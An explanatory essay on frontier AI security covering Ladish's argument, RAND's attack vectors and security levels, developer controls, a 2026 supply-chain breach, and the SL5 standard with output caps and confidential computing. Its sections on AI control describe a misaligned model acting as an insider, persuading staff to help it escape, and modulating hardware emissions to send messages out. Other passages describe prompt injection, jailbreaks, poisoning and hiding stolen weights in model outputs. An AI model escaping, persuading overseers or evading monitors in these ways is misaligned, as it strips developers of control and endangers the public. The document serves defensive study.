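# Is securing frontier AI an engineering problem? Existing security techniques, alignment research and incentives

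## The claim that AI security needs engineering and alignment needs science

AI security is the part of computer security that protects AI systems from theft and manipulation. Increasingly, it also has to contain AI systems that misbehave without any outside attacker. Much of this work focuses on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which a few companies train at great expense. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model.

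Security engineering and alignment both affect whether such a model does what it should. Security engineering is the craft of building systems that keep working as intended under attack, and people have practiced it for decades. Alignment, a much younger field, is the attempt to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody checks. Neither can replace the other, because thieves can steal a perfectly aligned model, and a well-guarded model may still pursue aims that nobody intended.

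In a February 2024 conference talk, Jeffrey Ladish argued that AI companies could not yet protect their model weights against the strongest states, but that doing so, unlike alignment, required no new fundamental science. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and previously worked on security at the AI developer Anthropic. The talk, which he published that July as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), ranked the problem among the most tractable in AI safety, meaning the most likely to yield to more money, people and time. If he was right, companies and governments can buy this kind of security whenever they decide to, without waiting for the new ideas that alignment needs.

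### What there is to attack

A frontier AI system includes much more than its weights. In his talk, Ladish listed the other parts: the developers' computers, with their email and shared documents; the machines that collect and process training data; the code repository; the interfaces customers use to reach the model; and the software libraries, written and hosted by other people, that all of these depend on.

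Model weights are the main target for thieves. In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), a podcast interview, Ladish observed that Chinese hackers who stole plans for the American F-35 fighter still had to learn how to build an aircraft, whereas someone who steals weights can use them almost immediately. The thief can also remove the model's safety training. Ladish's group did this to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

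A model's weights are stored in data centres, on servers with the specialised chips that train and run it. An intruder can reach them over the network or by entering the building. A report on weight theft by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Attackers can also get in through staff, by tricking, bribing or threatening them, or by getting a spy hired. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ talked its way into the chip designer Nvidia and took source code and about 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. It used no zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and Ladish thought it only a slight exaggeration to call the group teenagers. Suppliers are another way in. Ladish says the F-35 thieves started with the less secure of the many contractors and worked inward. AI developers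 also depend on suppliers, including chip makers, cloud companies and the maintainers of free software.

The public interface has to be open to strangers because the company sells access to its model. Customers cannot access the weights through it, but they may find a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its developer has forbidden. They may also collect enough answers to train another model on them, which is known as distillation. Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser, a shell or email, read text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text so that the agent follows them, using whatever access its owner has given it. Material planted in the training data can also change how the trained model behaves (data poisoning).

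These weaknesses differ in kind. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a framework for testing agents by attacking them, classes a model server without a login as an infrastructure failure, a tool description with hidden instructions as semantic manipulation, and a model that is consistently vulnerable to jailbreaks as an alignment failure. According to the framework, establishing that a vulnerability exists also means something different for each kind. One successful connection proves that a server accepts connections without a login, and requiring a login fixes the problem. A jailbreak that worked once proves less, because the model may refuse the next time, and blocking one wording doesn't block the others.

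### Ladish's argument

Spelled out, the argument of the talk has five premises.

1. Protecting model weights requires no new fundamental science. Alignment, Ladish thought, does require going where nobody has been before.
2. For each component of the system, experts have already worked out how to write secure code and build secure hardware. Much of the job is to hire such people and apply what they know.
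3. Some novel research and development remains. His example was a version of the hardware security module, a chip built only to perform security operations, that would guard weights.
4. The companies then stood between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels, which runs from SL1, protection against amateurs, to SL5, protection against the top operations of the strongest states.
5. Their incentives might carry them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5, which is the level they need.

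He concluded that the problem was solvable, that the companies would not solve it by themselves, and that governments would have to join in.

The first and third premises are compatible only if research differs from fundamental science, as it does in the case Ladish picked. Modern phones have a separate security chip that protects the secrets stored on it even when an attacker controls the rest of the phone, and a module for weights would apply the same idea to a far larger file. But applying it is slow work. More than two years after the talk, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed designing and building such a module among the ten most important tasks in the field, based on ratings from experts in industry, government and civil society.

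Ladish called the fourth premise an informed guess, and outsiders have little besides such guesses to rely on. Lisa Thiergart guessed slightly higher in *Security*, a talk from 2025 or later. She said that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, a few were perhaps starting on SL4, and some were well below all of these levels.

The argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the conclusion. Even if experts can secure each component, it does not follow that anyone can secure the whole system, and Ladish himself told his audience that complexity was their enemy. The defender has to close every path through the developers' laptops, the libraries, the cloud and the staff, including paths through companies it does not control, because an attacker needs only one. When asked about SL5 on AXRP two months later, Ladish could not name an organisation that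 had clearly reached it, though he thought some defence companies and intelligence agencies might have.

It would also be hard to tell whether the security worked. Ladish pointed out in the same interview that an engineer who keeps a service running can measure its uptime, but a security team that has seen no break-in cannot tell whether its defences held, nobody tried, or somebody got in unseen. He cited leaked records of the US National Security Agency, which list many targets that never publicly reported a breach. This weakens the case for calling the problem "engineering", since engineers mostly improve what they can measure. Ladish proposed having government attackers test the companies, because the strongest states do things that no hired tester may legally do, such as planting spies. That is sensible, but it means that a company could spend everything Ladish asked for and still be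 unable to show, on its own, that its defences worked.

### A narrow claim and a broad one

Ladish was speaking only about the theft of weights. RAND limited its report in the same way, excluding data poisoning, the misuse of legitimate customer access, and prompt injection that does not lead to running code.

Within that boundary, the weights are comparatively easy to defend. They fill terabytes, so a thief has to move a conspicuous amount of data, and most people who use a model never need to read the file itself. RAND chose to study weights partly because it judged them more tractable to protect than a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Source code is also small, and many more people have to work with it. On AXRP, Ladish called it much harder to secure than weights and plausibly more important, because a thief could use it to train a stronger model.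 The narrow claim that protecting weights requires no new fundamental science therefore concerns one of the easier of a developer's own assets to protect.

The broad claim is that existing techniques suffice for all of AI security, from stolen weights to hijacked agents. Ladish did not make this claim in the talk, and his premises do not support it. They are about computers, buildings and people, which security engineers have protected before, whereas a language model that takes instructions in ordinary prose is a newer kind of component.

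People who work on the wider field tend to stop short of the broad claim. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, holds that defenders must use traditional cybersecurity and extend it to deal with poisoned data and the triggers. Gekker and colleagues deny that AI security is simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity, but they would build new methods only where they are needed for risks specific to AI. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security services, and the paper discloses that these companies could profit if its advice is adopted. The same authors had little commercial reason to recommend reusing existing methods, so that part of their position is more persuasive.

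How much of the problem is new depends on where one thinks the weakness lies. Two anonymous participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, disagreed about this. One wrote that the vulnerability is in the surrounding AI system, not in the model. The other saw a flaw in the model's architecture, which processes every prompt identically whether it comes from an administrator or a user, and inferred that only safeguards outside the model can help. Both would spend the money on the surrounding system, where existing techniques apply. But if the second participant is right, those techniques limit the damage without fixing the flaw.

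### When the model is the intruder

The line between security and alignment blurs when the model itself may try to escape. A misaligned agent inside a developer's network is much like a disloyal employee. It has legitimate access to the developer's systems and knowledge of how they work, and it may use both against the developer. Gekker and colleagues therefore count containing potentially malicious agents as part of AI security. The AI safety literature calls this approach AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model that one does not fully trust.

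On AXRP, Ladish described which defences against hackers also work against a model trying to escape. Insider-threat programmes help because they keep any single person from being able to hand over the weights, and an escaping model might well try to recruit such a person. Least privilege, the rule of giving each person or program only the access its task needs, also helps. Searching the logs for odd events should catch a model going where it shouldn't as well as a human intruder.

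Defences against human spies carry over much less well to persuasion by a model. A human spy can seldom talk several colleagues into joining a theft, but a very persuasive model might do so after months of working beside them. Ladish thought that an air gap (a complete separation from outside networks) and defence in depth (several independent barriers, so that one failure does not expose everything) could still contain a system somewhat better than the best human hackers. He knew of no comparable protection for the people who have to read the model's output. He also expected that, at some level of capability, control would become unlikely to succeed. From that point on, security would depend on alignment, and therefore on the science that, under the narrow claim, security should not need.

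### An earlier version and an early dissent

The idea goes back to *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), a forum post that Ladish, then at Anthropic, wrote with the AI governance researcher Lennart Heim. Its tone was gloomier. Ladish and Heim noted that the paper introducing GPT-3 had 31 authors, and that the core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code, any of which might hide a flaw. They thought defending against ordinary criminals was manageable and defending against states extremely difficult, but they still considered the effort worthwhile. They did not yet contrast security with alignment. If anything, they treated the two fields as related, and urged alignment researchers to learn the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system can be made to fail.

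One commenter on the post, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, doubted that such systems could ever be secured against hostile states. The commenter said that truly secure infrastructure would require designing and manufacturing the hardware in-house and running only software mathematically proven correct. No individual would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than the worst-case number of spies. Any exception, such as a chip made elsewhere or a rented data centre, would let a compromise in and allow it to spread.

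The reader also disputed the contrast between the two fields, before Ladish had drawn it, arguing that information security is hard in the way alignment is hard because it too tries to make machines enforce a part of what humans value. The argument has some merit, but "Nobody outside this group may copy this file" is far easier to write down than everything a developer would want a model to do or not do. The reader's point about cost is a stronger objection to Ladish's claim. People already know how to do most of the things on the reader's list, except proofs for large programs, which the reader described as still in their infancy. But the reader doubted that anyone would accept the expense and delay of doing them all together.

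### What "suffice" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "suffice". Saying that existing techniques suffice may mean that a suitable technique exists, either proven in use or in published work, that it works against a given attacker, or that it is actually in place. Two break-ins that Ladish and Heim discuss illustrate the difference. They thought that good security practices could have stopped Lapsus$ from breaking into Nvidia, or at least made the attack much more expensive, so the problem was what the company had in place. Governments also used software from the Israeli firm NSO Group to spy on iPhone owners, who had a well-designed phone and did not click on anything. The attacker gained control when the phone processed an incoming message. The phone's defences were running, but an attacker with millions of dollars to spend got past them.

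Assessing a case such as weight theft or prompt injection means asking whether a technique exists, whether it works at the level required, whether it is deployed, and who pays for it.

The required security level depends on which attackers an organisation can reasonably expect. Ladish set it at SL5 for frontier weights because he thought the strongest states would make the leading companies a priority. A shop that lets an agent answer its email has to worry mainly about fraudsters. A technique that passes the first two tests can still go unused because the organisation that would have to pay for it is not the one that would suffer most without it. Ladish believed that OpenAI would survive the theft of its weights and remain a very successful company, while most of the harm he feared would fall on people with no say in its security budget.

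## Stolen model weights: RAND's attack list and security levels

The security levels that Ladish used come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 report on weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more used to work at such companies. The others were government specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

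RAND began by listing ways to steal weights, then looked for a real case of each attack, against any kind of computer system, to keep imaginary ones off the list. An attack without a public precedent stayed on the list only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several testified that it had happened in secret. A few entries, mostly methods used by intelligence agencies, therefore depend on testimony that outsiders cannot check.

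### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

The final list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four of the categories are running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining access controls and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks and stray signals, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or extortion of staff. A vector only has to bring the attacker closer to the weights, and a real theft would probably combine several.

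The break-in at LastPass, which stores its customers' passwords, began with unauthorised code. The attackers installed a keystroke recorder on an employee's personal computer through a flaw in a media program, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. They then used the employee's password to reach sensitive company material. RAND's examples of misused credentials include the theft of customer data from the retailer Target. The thieves first broke into Target's heating and air conditioning contractor, then used that firm's access to Target's network. The CIA and German intelligence undermined access controls by secretly owning Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakening the encryption in its products.

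Ordinary good practice could have stopped the first two attacks. The employee could have installed the update, and Target could have kept its heating contractor away from customer data. But a customer of Crypto AG who followed every recommended practice would still have been using a sabotaged device.

Only five of the 38 attack vectors are specific to AI. Security engineers have met the other 33 before, which is good evidence for Ladish's first premise. The five include tampering with machine-learning software and copying a model from its answers. The experts were much less sure about these attacks, and most agreed that nobody knew how feasible they were.

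According to RAND, the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, have already leaked irreversibly. RAND cites news reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

### Five classes of attacker and the levels that should stop them

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. It asked the experts to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each attack would be for each class against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND assigned defences against each attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. For example, eight attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for the other two, so a company needs defences against them only from SL4 upward. RAND then revised the levels in further rounds with the experts.

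The table shows the first four levels. Each level also requires everything in the levels below it. SL5 is meant to defend against the fifth class, the few top-priority operations of the most capable states.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Login with a second factor, least privilege, regular updates, commercial security products | No set number |
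| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, hardware security keys for login, outside reviews | No set number |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, checks on suppliers | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing, audited hardware | Four |

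SL2 consists mostly of applying well-known security measures everywhere. It does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. From SL3 on, the defender has to assume that attackers already have an advantage such as an employee's access or a zero-day.

At SL4 the most critical points can no longer depend on software or general-purpose hardware, which may mean changing how data centres are set up. This requirement and the four layers are needed because a state may have many zero-days. A monitoring program and a second barrier can stop an attacker with two zero-days, but may not stop one with fifty, who can break the monitoring program as well.

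The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3, but they disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore more like an average of conflicting opinions than a professional consensus, so a company that has adopted every SL4 measure has less reason to trust its label than a company at SL2.

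### The measures RAND put first

In its summary, RAND picked out eight urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented. It judged that developers could achieve most of these within about a year if they prioritised them. The two general measures are to have a security plan aimed at weight theft and to build defence in depth.

*Few central copies.* Companies commonly try to limit the number of copies of valuable data because an attacker needs to steal only the least secure one. The same applies to model weights, but they are harder to keep in one place than most secrets because developers need them for training, research, internal use and the public service, and sometimes on a customer's own machines.

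Limiting the number of people with access to the weights applies least privilege, a familiar security principle. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND was particularly worried about "break glass" access, which lets someone in the legal department, for example, obtain every encryption key in an emergency. That person may have no technical training, and their access bypasses most of the other defences.

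*Hardened interfaces.* This measure needs more adapting. RAND recommends that researchers run and modify a model through a small piece of trusted software that allows only simple operations and makes copying difficult. The principle is old, but somebody has to design the operations for AI research, and researchers will keep asking for new ones.

Intelligence agencies and defence companies have long run insider-threat programmes, so the methods exist. Technology companies may find these programmes unpleasant. At SL4, the programme includes occasional tests of employees' integrity.

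*Outside red teams.* A red team attacks a system to test it, and companies in many industries hire one. RAND asks for an elite team that sees the design and code and also tests what a dishonest employee could do. At SL4, the team should include people with intelligence agency experience, who are harder to hire.

*Confidential computing* uses hardware that protects data from the rest of the machine during processing. RAND thought it harder to implement than the other seven measures, and in mid-2024 said it wasn't ready for production. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to particular machines, but the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips.

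Anthropic made a similar division between old and new security measures in May 2025, when it introduced ASL-3, a stricter set of protections that it said included more than 100 controls. It described many of them, such as two-person approval and a list of permitted software, as best practice from other security-conscious organisations. It singled out a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights as more specific to protecting weights.

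If the weights fill two terabytes and output is capped at one megabyte per second, copying them out takes about 23 days, during which the defender may notice. A researcher who only reads a model's answers would hardly notice the cap, since text takes up very little space. A service with millions of customers sends out far more data, and a patient thief could hide the theft in that traffic. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely burdened legitimate users, while others thought they would fail and also severely harm legitimate use.

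### What developers have put in place

RAND's year ended in 2025. Anthropic has since published the most detailed account of its defences, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February of that year. It describes ten notable controls. Several of them carry out RAND's priorities or support them:

- The company caps outgoing data, and technical rules keep weights from being written to storage outside its security perimeter.
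- A second employee has to approve access to weights.
- Staff log in with hardware keys on approved devices, which run only approved software.
- Anyone with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations even when the credentials are valid.

These are real improvements, and almost all of them apply techniques from elsewhere. The list does not include confidential computing or an insider-threat programme, but these omissions prove little because it covers only ten out of more than a hundred.

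Anthropic's ASL-3 standard differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections address most attackers who do not work for a state. It excludes state programmes that target the company specifically and roughly ten private groups with comparable resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Many of the employees best placed to steal the weights fit that definition. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so by its own account Anthropic was aiming for less than SL3.

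The company's next report, in August 2026, kept these exclusions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. It also redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which six. The redactions may be prudent, but they prevent outsiders from judging how well more than half of the controls work.

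Anthropic also expected the task to become harder. New computing capacity comes from several providers, some less secure than others, which gives attackers more places to try. Attackers gain from better models faster than defenders improve. And as the company makes its models harder to misuse or copy through the public service, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A company that makes no further progress on RAND's measures may therefore become less secure.

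In February 2024 Ladish guessed that the companies were between SL2 and SL3, and the latest outside estimate is not much better. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the account and said RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

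That objection matters for the exact rating, because outsiders can't count security layers. But Anthropic's own exclusions suggest about the same level. Nearly three years after Ladish's talk, the two companies seem to have moved up by less than one level, although RAND thought most of its urgent measures would take about a year. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security among the areas where the company must improve quickly and dramatically.

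### The supply-chain attack of May 2026

An attack in May 2026 shows how a company can have the right control and still be broken into. On 11 May a group called TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in how TanStack, a free toolkit for building web applications, publishes its software packages. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, the group released 84 malicious files across 42 packages, and the same campaign compromised more than 170 packages from various projects that day. A worm then infected the machines of developers who installed the packages.

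Two of those machines belonged to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached some of the company's internal code repositories and stole a limited set of credentials. The affected repositories also held the certificates that prove a program comes from OpenAI. The company replaced the certificates, and everyone using its Mac applications had to update by 12 June. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

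After an earlier incident involving Axios, OpenAI had sped up the introduction of several controls, including a setting that makes a computer refuse any package released too recently. This helps because people often discover malicious releases soon after they appear. OpenAI was introducing the controls in phases, and the two machines did not yet have the new configuration, which it says would have blocked the download.

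The failure here was in deployment. The technique existed, and by OpenAI's account it was strong enough to have stopped these attackers. This is the kind of failure to expect if Ladish is right. It also shows why deploying a known technique is hard, since a large company cannot change every machine at once and the attackers needed only two that it had not reached.

Following RAND's lower levels would not have guaranteed a better outcome. Under SL1, a company is supposed to check the reputation of software before using it, and TanStack's reputation was good. The higher levels require the company to inventory all its software and its suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. For free packages, that means holding volunteers to a frontier developer's security standard, which no developer can do alone.

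Suppliers can also create security risks. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. The key let them use the models but not copy the weights.

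### Ideas are harder to guard than files

A developer that protected its weights perfectly could still lose much of what makes them valuable if its algorithmic insights leaked. These are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's July 2026 sequel by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls nearly threefold each year.

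A thief needs data and a large number of chips to turn a stolen technique into a model, but a state or a rival company may have both. A good technique can also improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights are a single model that will become outdated.

The main defences for weights depend on the weights being a single large file. A developer can keep the file on a few servers, count its copies and limit how fast it can be transferred out. None of that works for an idea that exists in source code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal such an idea. With a cap of one megabyte per second, terabytes of data take weeks to transfer, but a page of notes still goes through immediately.

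The follow-up report uses the same method as the first. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. The experts consulted rated attacks that exploit people as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. Attackers often don't need to break in, because employees give information away at conferences, at parties or in casual conversation.

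Since a company cannot lock an idea in one place, the report relies on compartmentalisation, which means dividing up projects so that few people know the whole of anything important. Intelligence services have long worked this way, but the technique hinders researchers more than securing weights does. They can use a model through a restricted interface and hardly notice, but they become less productive if they may not discuss a problem with the team next door.

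The first two levels cost little and consist mostly of ordinary good practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can probably start now on ISL3 too, which adds formal document classification, separated networks and an insider-threat programme. These measures should stop an outsider who breaks into one account from finding everything, and they make large-scale copying riskier for employees.

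ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the company works. Staff might need government-standard vetting and work in isolated, shielded rooms, with restrictions on their travel and on whom they talk to. Some of this may be impossible without government help. Even with these measures, a researcher who leaves for a competitor will still know what they learned at the company.

The levels for insights build on those for weights, partly because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. A company may still choose different levels for the two. For example, it might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Another reason is that level 4 is much more disruptive when applied to ideas than to a file.

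Protecting ideas may be worthwhile even if it only delays a leak. At the historical rate of progress, a rival who learned of a year's advances twelve months late, and discovered none of them independently, would need almost three times as much computing power in the meantime to match the same performance. The real advantage would be smaller because rivals make their own discoveries.

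## Security Level 5: defending against the strongest states

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach SL5, the top of its scale. Companies could not buy the necessary products off the shelf, so someone would have to develop them. But RAND had excluded from SL5 any measure that needed novel research or might prove infeasible. If it judged the measures correctly, SL5 fits Ladish's description of a large engineering job that needs no new science.

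Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) detailed part of that job in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort whose technical group has about 100 people from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though not all of them necessarily endorse the result. The draft (version 0.1) covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It adds these to the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

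### The attacker and the five streams

The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything public. The attackers can also use infrastructure and access their state has built up over decades. The head start in skills is realistic. RAND cites an earlier finding that the median zero-day stays hidden from outsiders for five years after an exploit developer finds it. Chinese law also requires people who find a flaw to tell the state before they tell the company that could fix it.

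Thiergart and colleagues assume the defender is an AI company that is close to automating its own research. Such a company would earn a growing share of its money from using its best model internally, so it could afford to cut that model off from the internet. The draft covers protecting research, software, training inputs and model outputs as well as weights, and preventing sabotage as well as theft. Its scope is broader than that of RAND's report or Ladish's claim.

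| Stream | Main requirements | Least settled part |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Air gap, isolated enclaves for weights, a hardware cap on outgoing data | Whether long-distance links can withstand the strongest states |
| Physical | Sealed and shielded rooms, interlocking doors, alarms | Whether a company can credibly certify its own rooms |
| Machine | Accelerators that protect weights from their own host and resist tampering | Whether suitable chips will exist in time |
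| Personnel | Five levels of vetting, monitoring, two-person rules | Whether private vetting can be good enough |
| Supply chain | Inspection of parts and suppliers, screening of outside data | Whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data |

Governments have used some of the required measures for decades. Others exist in early versions, and screening outside data still needs a research breakthrough.

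### What governments already do

Most of the physical requirements come from the rules for the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside.

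The rooms also block radio signals, because electronic equipment gives off faint emissions that a skilled listener can use to recover data. Racks that process the protected models have an additional shield that must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. One reason for this shield, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

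The network rules also follow government practice. Everything used to develop, train or internally run the protected models sits on a network with no outside connection. Within it, weight enclaves hold the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only tested, signed code, so researchers cannot program there interactively. A model that does research can still run its experiments on confined machines elsewhere in the network, which keeps unreviewed code away from the weights.

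Data sent between two buildings passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers. The NSA uses the same rule. Crypto AG sold its customers sabotaged devices, but a sound second device from another manufacturer would have kept their messages secret.

Only staff with the highest of the five clearances may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references.

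These techniques are in use, but it is much less certain that they would stop this attacker. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached machines with no internet connection and used at least four zero-days. RAND also lists the Vault 7 leak, which exposed the CIA's hacking tools, and several cases in which Chinese groups obtained NSA exploits years before the public learned of them. Both agencies presumably followed most of the rules that the draft recommends to companies. The rules slow attackers down and increase their risk, but a developer that copies them should not expect to do better than the agencies that wrote them.

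### Capping the data that leaves

The cap on outgoing data is more promising because it does not depend on detecting the thief. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware at the edge of each enclave that limits how fast any data can leave. Even if every other network defence fails and nobody notices, the weights can only leave slowly. They do not specify a limit in the draft, because the right one depends on the model's size and how long a theft can take before it stops mattering.

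If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, the number of seconds a thief needs to transfer them is 16 trillion divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 32 megabits per second | About 6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years |

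Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and take up about four bytes each. A public service that sends out a million tokens a second needs 32 megabits per second of bandwidth for its output alone. A thief who took over that whole stream could steal the weights in about six days.

Internal use needs far less bandwidth. One megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for 600 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A company that had automated its research might run many more agents than that, so the draft suggests ways to save bandwidth. The enclave can send only the model's answer, without its written reasoning. It can also send a short plan for a weaker model outside to carry out.

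The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits, perhaps because they were thinking of different services. A cap that suits researchers would shut down a public chatbot.

The cap also relies on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines thieves who compress the weights before sending them. If a thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, sending it would take 46 days instead of 185, so the cap needs a generous margin. A network cap also doesn't stop somebody from walking out with a disk. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so searches, doors and two-person rules still matter.

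Developers that train one model across several sites would be the most constrained. The sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest one exchange a day for some kinds of training, but they call the idea speculative and say that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

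*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) offers a different defence for public services, which cannot operate under a low cap. The paper considers a thief who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the computer generates that randomness from a starting number, the seed. A second, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed can therefore work out almost exactly what the answer should have been. Checking an answer is also more efficient than generating one, since the server can process all the tokens at once.

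To hide data, the thief has to change some tokens, and the check exposes the changes. Tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic make some tokens uncertain, so the thief can still hide a little data in them. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method limited what a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. At the same ratio, the six days in the example above would become more than three years.

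That would make a public service much safer, but only against a thief who wants to stay hidden. One who doesn't mind being caught could take over 10,000 servers and have each send a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone reacts. The largest model tested was also small by frontier standards. Still, this research is consistent with Ladish's argument, since it applies known ideas about hidden messages to a new channel.

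### Confidential computing, step by step

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a model cannot run on encrypted weights. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference explains that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. The accelerators, which are specialised AI chips, plug into a general-purpose computer called the host. On an ordinary server, an intruder who controls the host can read this data while the model runs.

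Confidential computing confines the readable weights to protected hardware. In the version that the SL5 draft calls for, the accelerator itself provides the protection:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator, which serves as its identity. The host cannot read the key.
2. When the accelerator starts, it checks that its firmware (its built-in software) carries the manufacturer's signature, and it records what it has loaded.
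3. It signs this record with its key and sends it to the owner of the weights, who can verify that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. This step is called attestation.
4. The owner then sends the weights in encrypted form. The accelerator shuts the host out of the relevant part of its memory and only afterwards decrypts them.
5. The accelerator runs only signed programs, and encrypts whatever it passes to other accelerators.
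6. It encrypts the results before it lets the host back into that memory.

With confidential computing, an intruder who fully controlled the host would see only encrypted data. Experts who disagreed about much else told RAND that this technique was the right next step for protecting weights.

Confidential computing reached AI chips only in 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, and Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short of SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so the accelerator cannot keep the host out by itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

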